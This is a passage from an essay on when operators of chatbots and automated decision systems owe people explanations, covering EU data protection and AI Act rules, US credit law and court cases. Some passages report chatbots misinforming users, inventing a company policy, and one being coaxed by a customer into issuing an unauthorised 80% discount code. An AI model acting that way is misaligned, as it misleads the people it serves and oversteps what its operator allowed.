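Strandburg (2019), in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools*, notes that the debate has focused mainly on explanations for the people a decision affects. Pamuk wants governments to justify whole systems to the public, in terms ordinary citizens can understand and by standards set through politics. The city would then have to defend both the income limit and its use of an assistant to apply it. The tenant could join others in opposing either, but the justification wouldn't show whether the assistant had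 recorded his income correctly. For questions about opening hours, the city might only have to publish the assistant's error rate and explain why it doesn't just refer people to a web page.

### Correction, appeal, compensation and testing

People who demand an explanation often want something else as well, and they can sometimes get it without one:

| What the person wants | Tenant | Visitor | Is an explanation necessary? |
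|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | The right income in his file | The right opening hours | He must see the recorded income, but she only has to report the error |
| Appeal | A new decision by someone with authority | Nothing to appeal | It helps him decide whether to appeal and on what grounds |
| Compensation | The missed payments, and perhaps the interest on a loan he took out | Perhaps her bus fare | Usually only proof of the mistake and the loss |
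| Assurance of testing | Error rates for recorded incomes | Error rates for opening hours | No, but somebody must publish the tests |

An explanation alone provides none of these. Vredenburgh notes that if there is no appeals process, a claimant can't overturn a refusal by explaining what is wrong with it. The tenant could know exactly which figure was wrong and still have no way to get his money.

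The information the tenant needs for an appeal depends on his objection. Buijsman distinguishes objections to the data, to missing information and to the reasoning. If the city shows the tenant the income it recorded, he can correct a wrong figure without knowing how the model works. If the figure is right but he believes the assistant ignored a deduction, he needs to know how it calculated his eligible income. Buijsman sees no good substitute for an explanation when someone disputes the reasoning behind a decision.

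The developer most needs an explanation for the wrong opening hours. She has to find out whether the model used an outdated page or made up the hours, because otherwise the next visitor may get the same answer. The visitor can reasonably expect the city to fix the problem, but that doesn't entitle her to hear how it arose. Test results would have been more useful to her than an explanation. If the city had told her beforehand that the assistant gets one in fifty questions about opening hours wrong, she might have phoned before setting out.

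## What the law requires to be explained

If the tenant lives in the European Union, he can appeal to law as well as to moral argument. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs what organizations do with information about people, whatever software they use. The AI Act governs AI systems and adds duties for uses it classes as high-risk. Both laws include a right to an explanation, but under different conditions. The GDPR's right can cover a refusal by a system that runs on written rules even when the AI Act's does not.

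### Decisions without a human

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Article 22(2) allows such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorizes it, or if the person has explicitly consented. The Court of Justice of the European Union read Article 22(1) as a prohibition in principle in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023), so an organization that makes such a decision without a valid exception breaks the law even if nobody complains. When an exception applies, the person must at least be able to get a human to intervene, express their view and contest the decision.

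Article 15(1)(h) adds that if a person asks, the organization must disclose that it makes such decisions about her, provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", and tell her what the consequences may be. Neither article mentions an explanation. Recital 71 does, but recitals are introductory paragraphs that give a law's reasons and aren't binding by themselves, so lawyers disagreed for years about whether a right to an explanation existed.

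Article 22 also doesn't mention AI or any other technique. A ten-line program that compares an income with a limit is automated processing, just as a language model is. The best argument for excluding such a program comes from recital 71, which describes the decisions as evaluating personal aspects of someone. That argument wouldn't help the city, because an income test evaluates the tenant's economic situation. It might help a bank whose software only carries out a customer's request to cancel a card.

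The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to reword Article 22 of the GDPR as a list of cases in which organizations may make automated decisions. Under the proposal, an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. This would make automation easier to justify, but the proposal has no legal effect unless the European Parliament and the Council adopt it. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, did not change Article 22 of the GDPR.

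### When a score is already the decision

SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and passes the scores to lenders. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA what it knew about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but withheld the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that its clients made the lending decisions. If that were right, SCHUFA would have made no automated decision and would owe her nothing under Article 15(1)(h). The lender might have to explain the score to her, but it generally wouldn't have the information to do so.

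The Court of Justice closed this gap by holding that calculating a score is itself a decision under Article 22(1) if the lender "draws strongly" on the result. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to a refusal. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the Court relied on this finding in its ruling. The judgment is therefore harder to apply when nobody knows how often the people who receive an output depart from it.

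### A phone contract for ten euros a month

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, a phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her creditworthiness too low. When she asked how it had reached that result, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The information it sent her even indicated that her credit was very good.

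An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough. Vienna's city authorities then declined to enforce the ruling because they thought the company had already met its duty. The customer sued again, and the court asked an expert what she would need. His list included her data, the mathematical formula, the value the company had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. He also wanted her to see scores the same formula had produced in the six months before and after hers, so she could check the information.

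On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a genuine right to an explanation of both how the automated mechanism works and its result in their case. However complex the calculation, the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this requirement. The person must be able to understand which of her data the company used and, according to the Court's non-binding press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), how the company used them.

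The Court suggested to the Austrian court that, for profiling of this kind, it could be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. The Austrian court has to decide whether that would be clear enough in her case. The tenant, similarly, could be told that he would have qualified with €150 less a month. The Court didn't discuss the objections that Pamuk and others raise against counterfactual explanations.

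Article 15 also gives everyone access to the personal data an organization holds about them, whether or not it has made an automated decision. The tenant can therefore ask for the income on file and have a wrong figure corrected, even if he has no legal right to an explanation of the refusal.

Because the law requires an explanation of the procedure "actually applied", its standard resembles what researchers call faithfulness. Dun & Bradstreet had described a method that seemed to give the customer a good rating, but she had lost the contract because of a bad assessment. The Court required the company to explain the procedure behind that assessment. A bank would risk failing the same standard if it passed on its assistant's own account of a refusal, because that account may be unfaithful.

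A company that considers the information a trade secret must still give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court held that the GDPR does not permit an Austrian provision that generally denied access when it would reveal a trade secret. A bank could not simply refuse to discuss its system prompt or fraud rules, although an authority might let it withhold the exact text.

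### Which systems count as AI

The AI Act applies only to AI systems. Article 3(1), as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines one as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as content or decisions. The system may, but need not, adapt after people start using it. Recital 12 excludes systems that run on rules defined solely by people. According to Orrick's *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025), inference means roughly that a system creates output without being bound only by such rules.

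The AI Act's definition of an AI system excludes some rule-based software, but not all of it. The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) is meant to help organizations apply the definition. Reed Smith's *European Commission publishes guidelines on the definition of an AI system* reports that the guidelines count logic- and knowledge-based systems as AI, even though these use predefined rules and facts and don't learn from data. The guidelines exclude basic data processing, which Stevens & Bolton quotes them as describing as software that follows "predefined, explicit instructions". The Act also covers some AI systems that don't learn, since Article 10(6) sets separate data requirements for high-risk systems developed without training a model.

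A program that refuses benefit whenever income exceeds a limit is clearly excluded from the definition of an AI system. A program that combines hundreds of rules to work out which benefits a person qualifies for may be an AI system, even though people wrote every rule. The purely pattern-based version of DAISY, the dialogue manager that turns questions into database operations, could be classified either way. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) complains that the guidelines give examples with no obvious underlying logic and magnify contradictions already in recital 12.

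The guidelines also exclude some simple systems that learn from data. In *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties objects to the reasons for this. One reason is that long use of a method suggests it is only basic data processing, but the organization considers the length of use irrelevant. Another reason is that a basic statistical rule could match the system's performance. The objection has some force, because a person's interest in an explanation doesn't depend on the method's age or on whether a simpler one would have done as well. The guidelines are not binding, as the National Law Review's *Understanding the Scope of “Artificial Intelligence (AI) System” Definition* (2025) notes, so a court could draw the line elsewhere.

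### What the AI Act requires, and from when

The Act distinguishes between the provider, who develops an AI system or markets it under its own name, and the deployer, who uses it. If the city buys its assistant from a software company, the company is the provider and the city is the deployer. The duties that bear on explanation go to different people:

- Article 13 concerns what the provider owes the deployer. A high-risk system must be transparent enough for the city to interpret its output, and its instructions must state its accuracy and, where applicable, what it can do to help explain that output. The tenant gets nothing directly from this article.
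- Article 50(1) requires providers to design systems that interact with people so that users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. A notice at the start of the chat would do. Article 50(2) also requires machine-readable marks on generated text, with some exceptions.
- Article 86 is the right to an explanation. A person can use it if a deployer makes a decision on the basis of output from a system on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

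Article 86 doesn't require an account of how the model reached its output. It might be enough to tell the tenant that a language model read his income from his message, that an official or a rule compared it with the limit, and that his income was too high. The right to an explanation applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide one.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires that high-risk systems be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs are meant for monitoring the system and identifying risks, and the article doesn't expressly require storing all of the model's input. A city using such a system could therefore have logs that comply and still be unable to reconstruct a particular conversation.

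Regulation 2026/1744 entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed several of these duties. The dates are now:

| Provision | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Definition of an AI system | 2 February 2025 |
| Notice that the user is dealing with AI (Article 50(1)) | 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marks on generated text (Article 50(2)) | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems on the market before August |
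| Logs and transparency to deployers (Articles 12 and 13) | 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products |
| Right to an explanation (Article 86) | 2 August 2026 according to the timetable, but probably later in practice |

The timetable in Article 113 postpones only the first three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it applies from the general date of 2 August 2026. However, its right to an explanation covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies systems as high-risk is in the postponed part. A person who invoked Article 86 in October 2026 would be relying on a classification that does not apply until December 2027.

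Article 111(2) also suggests that the duty to explain may start later for some systems. If a high-risk system is already in use when the postponed rules take effect, the Act will apply to its operator only if the design changes significantly after that date. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The literal wording covers Article 86 as well, so a benefits office already using an assistant might owe no explanation under the Act until August 2030 if the design doesn't change significantly.

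Article 86 seems more likely to apply from the later date, but this is an inference from the text. Two points favour the earlier date. The European Parliament and Council justified the delay by the lack of technical standards and national authorities, but a city doesn't need a technical standard to tell someone what role its software played. The legislators could also have postponed Article 86 by name.

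### The three designs under both laws

Suppose the city's assistant refuses the tenant and no official takes part. The AI Act leaves the GDPR intact, so both laws can apply to the same refusal:

| Design | Automated decision under the GDPR? | AI system under the AI Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Rules throughout | Yes | No if people wrote all the patterns and rules as explicit instructions, but probably yes with a trained classifier |
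| Model interprets, rules act | Yes | Yes, though perhaps not a high-risk one |
| Model chooses the action | Yes | Yes, and probably high-risk |

The GDPR column follows almost directly from the wording of Article 22, because no human takes part in the decision and refusing an entitlement has legal effects. Since housing benefit isn't a contract, the city will probably also need a national law that authorizes the automation.

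When rules in code make the whole decision, it is easiest to see what the city must tell him. The city can give him the limit, his recorded income and the income at which he would have qualified. It shouldn't just send him the rule trace, because the Court ruled out a detailed description of all the steps. Somebody has to turn the trace into a short explanation.

When a language model interprets his message, the city might borrow SCHUFA's argument and claim that the model only prepared a decision that the rule then made. SCHUFA's argument failed because two companies shared the work and the customer risked getting an explanation from neither. The city's would probably fail for a different reason. The city runs both steps, and together they form one automated decision, so the model's reading of the message is part of the procedure actually applied. If the model recorded his yearly income as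 a monthly one, an explanation that mentioned only the income limit would leave out the step that went wrong.

It is less certain how much the city would have to explain about that step. Under the judgments, a person must be able to understand which data were used and on what principles, but the city doesn't have to provide activations or attribution scores. It could probably meet this requirement by telling him that a language model took the figure from his message, showing him the figure, and explaining what a different figure would have meant for the decision. He could then contest the refusal. A stricter court might also require the city to explain why the model misread his message, since complexity doesn't excuse a failure to explain, but no ruling has yet gone that far.

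When the model also chooses the action, the city may be unable to name a principle that the model applied. It could quote the policy in the prompt, but that would be accurate only if the model had followed it. Engineers could rerun the case many times with other incomes and report how the result changed, which comes close to what the Court suggested for profiling. If the reruns showed no stable pattern, the city would have no explanation to give and would be in breach of Article 15(1)(h). A court might go further and conclude that the city may not use such a system for these decisions at all.

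Under the AI Act, the middle design raises the hardest question. The Act lists as high-risk the systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. Article 6(3) exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they perform a narrow procedural task. Recital 53 gives the example of converting unstructured data into structured data, which nearly defines the interpretation step. But systems that profile people can't use the exemption. A provider could argue that the language model only extracts a number and that the separate rule evaluates the tenant. A regulator could reply that the city uses one assistant, which assesses the tenant's economic situation from start to finish. Both positions are reasonable, and which one prevails could decide whether Article 86 applies. The provider would have to document its assessment and register the system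 even if it relied on the exemption.

The situation changes again if an official makes the decision with the software's help. The GDPR's rules on automated decisions require that no human be meaningfully involved, whereas Article 86 requires only that the decision be based on the system's output:

| | Software decides alone | An official decides, using the output |
|---|---|---|
| Only explicit written rules | GDPR | Neither, unless the official nearly always follows the output |
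| High-risk AI system | GDPR | Article 86 of the AI Act, once it applies |

The exception in the top right cell applies the SCHUFA judgment, which involved two companies, to a single office. That extension is plausible, but the court did not rule on it in that case. A tenant who gets no explanation under either law may still be entitled to reasons under national administrative law.

Most of what dialogue systems do affects people less than being refused a benefit. If a bank's assistant cancels the wrong card, this may count as a legal or similarly significant effect if the customer has no other way to pay. A freeze she can lift within a minute probably doesn't. Cancelling cards isn't on the list of high-risk uses, so Article 86 wouldn't apply even if a language model selected the action. She could still request her personal data, which should include her stored messages and probably the command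 the model derived from them. The visitor who received the wrong opening hours has no right to an explanation under either law, because nobody made a decision about her. She might be able to claim compensation for the wasted trip under other law. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed.

### Refused credit in the United States

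In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that turns down a credit application to give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The lender may not just cite its internal standards or say that her score was too low. The duty is the same whether a loan officer, a programmed rule or a language model made the decision, so a lender cannot avoid it by disputing what counts as AI or whether a human was involved.

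The duty covers more than new loans. If a customer asks her bank's assistant for a higher credit limit and it refuses, she is normally entitled to reasons. She may also be entitled to them if the assistant misreads a message and closes her credit card account, since closing an account without her agreement can count as adverse action. The rule wouldn't cover a debit card because it isn't credit.

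The reasons can be very short. The official commentary on Regulation B lets a lender write "length of residence" without saying whether the period was too short or why it matters. This tells the applicant less than the European standard, which might let her learn what would have changed the result. But the reasons must be the ones the lender actually relied on. If a language model produced a list of respectable reasons after the refusal, the list wouldn't satisfy the rule unless it matched the basis for the decision.

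In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that lenders may not use complex algorithms if doing so prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. The Bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, so a lender should check the circular's status before relying on it. The duty to give reasons comes from the statute and the regulation, so it doesn't depend on the circular.

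## Is an explanation still due when rules choose the action?

An American lender owes an applicant the same reasons for a refusal whichever software produced it. If the duty attaches to the refusal and not to the software, a bank whose rules in code choose every action seems to have an easy way to meet it. The bank states the rule and the facts, and it leaves out the language model that read the customer's message. Set out in steps, the argument is:

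1. An operator owes people explanations of the decisions that affect them, not of every process behind those decisions.
2. When rules in code choose a dialogue system's actions, those rules take the decisions that affect people.
3. Citing the rule and the recorded facts explains such a decision.
4. So the operator owes nobody an explanation of the language model.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject at least one of the three premises. The conclusion concerns only what the operator owes, so a developer may still have good reasons to study the model.

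### Robbins on decisions and the processes behind them

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, supports premise 1 with an example from home. He demands an explanation when his daughter hits her brother, but he doesn't mind if she suddenly starts dancing and can't say why. Hitting calls for an explanation because it hurts someone, so it would be silly to conclude from it that children must be able to explain everything they do. Robbins applies the same test to machines, counts violations of rights as harms, and holds that anyone who can't explain a harmful decision is doing wrong.

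Robbins criticizes the demand, common among companies and public bodies, that AI as such be explicable. He thinks an explanation should list the considerations behind a decision so that a human can accept, disregard, challenge or overrule it. It should therefore go to the person using the system, such as a loan officer. A rejected applicant who learns that her debts were too high for her income usually can't judge whether they were high enough to justify the refusal. Robbins grants that she may need the explanation for other purposes, such as contesting a mistake. A bank's customer would have to base a claim to an explanation on those purposes.

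The catch in his title concerns machine learning. If a model makes a decision that needs explaining, somebody has to check that it relied on acceptable considerations, so she must already know which ones are acceptable. Robbins argues that she could then write them into an ordinary program and do without the model. For example, a bank that knows that savings matter for a loan and height doesn't can write a rule based on savings. Sometimes an explanation reveals a consideration nobody had thought of, such as a particular eye colour in a diagnostic system Robbins imagines. Researchers could test whether eye colour indicates the disease and, if it does, put it into code as well. Robbins concludes that machine learning should make only decisions that need no explanation.

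With the catch, Robbins infers too quickly that if we know which reasons count, we can program them. A bank knows that a customer's wish to stop a lost card is a good reason to freeze it, but it can't list every way she might express that wish. So the catch is a strong argument when a program only has to weigh facts, but a weak one when the program must also recognize them. Robbins could accept a system in which a model recognizes the request and code does the rest, but he might not accept that nothing about the model needs explaining. If the model's reading of a message determined a harmful decision, his view would require the bank to stop using the model for that decision, which is more drastic than requiring an explanation.

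### Replies that do harm without any action

The argument assumes that a dialogue system affects people through its actions, such as cancelling a card. A reply can do it too.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the words "bereavement fares" in that reply linked to a page that said the airline didn't accept such requests after the trip. An employee on the phone put the reduced fare at about C$380 each way. There is no evidence that the employee told Moffatt whether applying after the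 trip was possible.

Moffatt paid $794.98 for the flight out and, five days later, $845.38 for the flight back. Moffatt applied for the reduced rate on 17 November. In February 2023, after many emails, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The airline offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt didn't accept.

Air Canada argued before the tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". It reasoned that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that it made no difference whether the information came from a static page or a chatbot. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and saw no reason customers should have to check one part of the website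 against another. It awarded $650.88 in damages, for a total of $812.02 with interest and fees.

All the harm came from a sentence in which Air Canada's chatbot misstated the airline's rule against late applications. The chatbot didn't book, cancel or refund anything, and staff applied the actual rule.

The record doesn't support the assumption in many reports that Air Canada's chatbot was a language model. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), for example, discusses the case under the heading of hallucinations. The tribunal noted that Air Canada had provided no information about the nature of its chatbot. In National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentations*, an airline spokesperson says the chatbot was developed before generative AI became available. If that is correct, somebody at the airline probably wrote the misleading sentence, and the case is about the kind of system that is easiest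 to explain.

The newspaper 浙江法治报 (2026) reports a Chinese case that certainly involved a language model. On 29 June 2025, a Mr Liang asked a general-purpose chat application, which a technology company had built on its own large language model, about applying to a university. It described a campus that didn't exist. When he objected, the application said again that the campus was real and offered him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400, according to Sixth Tone) if it turned out to be wrong. After he pasted in information from the university's website, it said it had been wrong and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan.

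The court dismissed the claim. Lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons summarize its reasons in CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026). The court found that an AI can't make a binding promise because the law doesn't recognize it as a person, and that nothing indicated the company had meant to make a promise through the AI. Liang couldn't reasonably rely on such a promise. The court treated the application as a service, not a product, so the company was liable only if it was at fault. It had displayed conspicuous warnings and used the accuracy measures usual in the industry. Liang had also suffered no actual harm. Neither side appealed, and the full judgment was still not public in February 2026.

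The two results are fairly easy to reconcile. Air Canada's chatbot answered a question about the airline's own fares and cost a passenger hundreds of dollars. The Chinese application made a mistake about a campus that its company didn't run, and the court could identify no loss to the user. An airline that switched to a language model would be in a position much closer to Air Canada's than to the Chinese company's.

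Courts also differ on how far users must check for themselves. Android Authority's *Court actually holds Google responsible for everything AI Overviews get wrong* (2026) describes a German ruling on the generated summaries above Google's search results. The summaries contained claims that two publishers ran scams. The court treated these as Google's own statements and rejected the defence that readers could follow the links. The summaries didn't come from a dialogue system, but a chatbot could produce the same accusation, and a warning to the user would do little for the accused business.

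Rules in code can't prevent such harms, and sometimes they only delay the disappointment. Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* retells a social media post about a small British shop. A customer reportedly spent an hour persuading the shop's AI chatbot to grant a discount and then raise it to 80%, and the chatbot produced a coupon code. The shop's ordering system rejected the code, but the customer paid a deposit on an order worth thousands of pounds anyway and put the code in the comments. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit. The rule protected the shop, but the chatbot had already led the customer to expect the discount.

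So premise 1 is acceptable only if "decisions" includes replies, in which case premise 2 is false wherever a model writes the replies. That doesn't establish that anyone is owed an account of the model. Moffatt needed money, and the tribunal awarded it without asking how the chatbot had come to be wrong. Air Canada's silence about its system didn't help its case. The Chinese company won partly by giving evidence of its precautions, which is information about the system but not an explanation of the false reply. Legal 500's *Deploying Chatbots, Don’t Overlook The Legal Risks* (2026) lists as unsettled how much oversight of a generative chatbot is reasonable and how often a business must test it.

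The cause of a false reply matters when a company wants somebody else to pay for it. Meghan Bridges, a litigator interviewed by National Magazine, imagines a company that investigates, concludes that the AI product was defective and brings its developer into the case. The developer could respond that the company had trained the product badly. Somebody would then have to show what went wrong inside the system, but the customer wouldn't have to wait for the answer.

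### A correct trace and a wrong result

Suppose the customer who typed "I lost my wallet, please cancel it" had left the wallet at a friend's house and gets it back the same evening. She needed a freeze, but the model output the command to start a cancellation. The rule trace correctly records that she was logged in, the card was active, the terms allowed cancellation and the code cancelled the card. She now has a useless card and must wait five days for a new one.

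The rules determined how the bank cancels a card, but not whether it would cancel or freeze this one. Had the model output the command to freeze, the same code would have frozen the card and produced an equally faultless trace. The European court reasoned similarly in *SCHUFA*, where it treated a score as the decision because the lender relied on it so heavily.

Premise 2 is false for messages like the customer's about her lost wallet, which have more than one reasonable reading. A defender of the premise can answer that she made the decision when she wrote "cancel", and that the model passed it on much as a keyboard passes on keystrokes. This is true of a message like "Cancel my credit card for good, I'm switching banks", but hers left the choice of command open. One could test for this by showing a message to twenty bank employees. If they all choose the same command, the model has merely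 transmitted the customer's decision, but if some would freeze the card and others would ask, the model has made a choice that she hadn't made. There will be borderline cases.

Sometimes no rule runs at all because of how the model reads a message. Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation* points out that a chatbot can receive a message that should start a legal process without sending it where it needs to go. A customer might write, "that €90 to the gym wasn't me", and the model might take it as a question about recent payments. The code lists her payments correctly, but nobody opens a dispute, the deadline for one passes, and the trace contains no refusal for her to contest. An auditor who checked only whether the software had followed its rules would find nothing wrong in either conversation.

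The woman with the cancelled card needs to know that the bank took "cancel it" as an instruction to cancel her credit card permanently. The bank can tell her so in one sentence if it has stored her message and the command. Explaining why the model interpreted her message that way is much harder and wouldn't get her a new card any sooner. That explanation becomes important when misreadings mainly affect one group of customers. Somebody then has to find the cause, though the explanation would go to an auditor or a regulator before it went to any one customer.

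### When the rule is the problem

Premise 3 is stronger than critics of automated decisions usually admit. The tribunal's decision in Moffatt's case illustrates this because it shows the arithmetic. With a reduced fare, the flight out would have cost 380 + 62.12 + 22.11 = $464.23, but the decision gives $474.23. The two tickets Moffatt bought cost 794.98 + 845.38 = $1,640.36, but the decision gives $1,630.36. Each error lowers the award by $10, so Moffatt apparently should have received $20 more. Anyone can find these errors from the stated rule and figures, without knowing what the tribunal member was thinking.

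A complete statement of the rule can still leave out the reasons for it, which may matter most to the person affected. Imagine that a bank's code blocks replacement cards to any address that the customer has changed in the past 30 days. A woman who has just moved into a shelter loses her wallet, and the bank tells her the rule and the date of her move. She now knows why no card is coming, but not whether the rule prevents much fraud or whether anyone considered people in her position. Vredenburgh defends a right to explanation that would also cover the main reasons for the rule, though her critics dispute this right.

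Premise 3 is false as stated, because citing a rule may not be enough of an explanation. But the rest of the explanation has to come from the people who wrote the rule. The objection therefore expands the operator's duty but does not require the operator to explain the model.

Even when rules choose the action, a model that words the explanation can cite a rule that doesn't exist. In April 2025, an AI support bot at Cursor, which makes a programming tool, told a developer that a new policy limited each subscription to one device. PYMNTS reports that no such policy existed and that a co-founder corrected the bot on Reddit after the story had spread. Customers therefore can't assume that a rule they are given in a chat is one the company wrote. The operator can prevent this by having code take the rule and the facts from the trace and insert them into a prewritten text.

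### What a bank can do instead of explaining

If the model can pick the wrong rule, the operator can try to make its errors harmless. Robbins gives the example of a model that flags a card payment as fraudulent, after which the bank locks the card until the customer confirms that she made the payment. He sees no good reason to demand an explanation from the model, because the customer makes the final decision and all that matters is whether the model works better than other methods. A dialogue system can similarly ask the customer before it cancels her card. If she later asks why the bank cancelled it, the bank can tell her that she agreed to it.

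Asking the customer to confirm works only if the question includes the difference that matters. "Cancel the card ending in 4417?" doesn't help a customer who has never heard of freezing a card, and mainly gives the bank a record it can hold against her. "Cancel it for good, or freeze it until you find it?" gives her a real choice. Robbins's own case is also less simple than he suggests, because the bank locks the card before the customer can confirm anything. He calls such false alarms annoying, but they are worse than that for someone at a hotel desk abroad whose phone has no signal. If the model misses a fraud, the bank doesn't ask the customer anything.

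Asking users to confirm an action also doesn't protect them from false information. Moffatt chose to book both flights, and another "Are you sure?" would have changed nothing, because booking was sensible if the chatbot was right.

A clarifying question can clarify what the lost-wallet message means before the system chooses a command. But in CALM, the system that Bocklisch and colleagues built, the model has to trigger that question, and it won't if it confidently misreads the message. The bank could instead write a rule that starts every cancellation by asking the customer whether to cancel or freeze. Customers who had already been clear would have to answer a needless question, but that seems a minor inconvenience when nobody can undo a cancellation.

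The bank could also make the action easier to undo by freezing the card at once and cancelling it only after 24 hours. The woman who got her wallet back would lift the freeze and might never care how the model had interpreted her message. She would still have to deal with any payment that failed in the meantime, and a customer who didn't notice the freeze would lose the card a day later. Undoing an action also tends to require a person with the authority to do it. From 1 January 2027, California will require businesses to offer customers a way out of the chatbot. According to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026), businesses must try to connect the customer to a person within 15 minutes or call back. That person can do little more than apologize if they can't see the conversation and change the result, and a customer who doesn't know anything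 is wrong won't ask to speak to someone.

Testing the interpretation step is the most general of these measures. Robbins thinks some systems should be judged on accuracy alone, and cites one that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It was right 93% of the time, compared with 73% for human operators, and was 30 seconds faster on average. At worst, he argues, it misses a case that the operator would have missed without it, though he concedes in a footnote that operators might come to trust it when it raises no alarm. A bank's interpretation step, however, stands between the customer and the rules, with no clerk also listening. A customer whose message it misreads may therefore be worse off than if the bank had never installed it.

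The testing would have to be thorough. Suppose a bank tries 3,000 messages about lost cards and the model never confuses freezing with cancelling. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is 3 divided by the number of tests, or 0.1%. At that rate, if the bank receives 100,000 such messages a year, up to 100 customers could still lose a card they wanted to keep. The average can also hide a group for whom the system works badly. Robbins mentions software that identifies cancerous moles better than dermatologists do but performs poorly on dark skin. He regards this as a failure of performance, not of explanation, and he is right that testing each group separately would reveal it. But to fix it, the engineers may need to know what the model relies on.

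### When no rule decides

The converse of the argument is that an operator owes an explanation whenever rules don't choose the action. This has some appeal, because the customer then has no rule in which to look up what will happen or against which to check how she was treated.

The converse, that an explanation is owed whenever no rule chooses the action, is false in general. No rule determines whether an assistant writes "sorry to hear that" or which of three suitable cafés it suggests first, and nobody is wronged if these choices go unexplained. Robbins gives the example of AlphaGo, which beat the world champion at Go without explaining any of its moves. The converse needs a condition about the stakes, and that condition then mostly determines when an explanation is owed.

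The same seems true when people use their discretion. If a bank employee waives a €15 fee because a customer asked nicely, nobody demands her reasons. But if she then refuses the next customer, who has the same account and fee, he can fairly ask why. She wouldn't have to quote a rule, but she'd need a better reason than her mood. OsloMet's *AI and explainability, a non-problem?* gives the usual reason for expecting an explanation, which is that without one we have no meaningful way to hold a decision-maker accountable.

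An operator who gives a model the same discretion will find that expectation harder to meet, because the model's stated reason may not reflect how it chose the action and doesn't commit it to acting the same way in the next conversation. Without a rule, the operator loses the easiest way to fulfill the duty to explain, though the lack of a rule isn't what creates that duty.

A rule in the prompt influences what the model does but, unlike a rule in code, doesn't guarantee it. Suppose a shop's prompt allows refunds for unopened goods within 30 days, and the assistant refuses a refund for an unopened kettle on day 12. The shop can't explain that by citing the rule, since the rule required the opposite. A refusal on day 40 agrees with the rule, but the rule may not be the reason for it. The model might have refused on day 12 too, perhaps because the customer was rude. To check, the shop could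 rerun the conversation 50 times with each date. If the model grants the refund every time on day 12 and refuses it every time on day 40, the date explains the refusal well enough for the customer's purposes. If it refuses about half the time on both days, citing the rule would be misleading.

Robbins's catch is persuasive here. The shop already knows that only the date and the seal matter, so it could put both in code, have the model find out what the customer bought, and skip the hundred reruns. That advice is less useful for a policy such as "be generous in cases of hardship", because people can recognize good reasons but can't list them in advance. If a refusal under such a policy could do serious harm, the shop should have a person decide.

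### Four cases

The strength of a person's claim depends on what the error cost her and on what she can do about it without an explanation:

| Case | What settled the outcome | What the operator owes her | Must someone explain the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong opening hours | The model's reply | The right hours | No |
| Misread cancellation | The model's command, then a rule | How the bank read her message, a new card and any fees it caused | Only if such misreadings form a pattern |
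| Refund refused by a model | The model's choice of action | Grounds that hold up in reruns, or a new decision | Yes, unless a person or a rule decides again |
| Wrongly told not to claim a benefit | The model's reply, and no rule ran | Notice of the error and the money she missed | Yes, but to whoever oversees the office |

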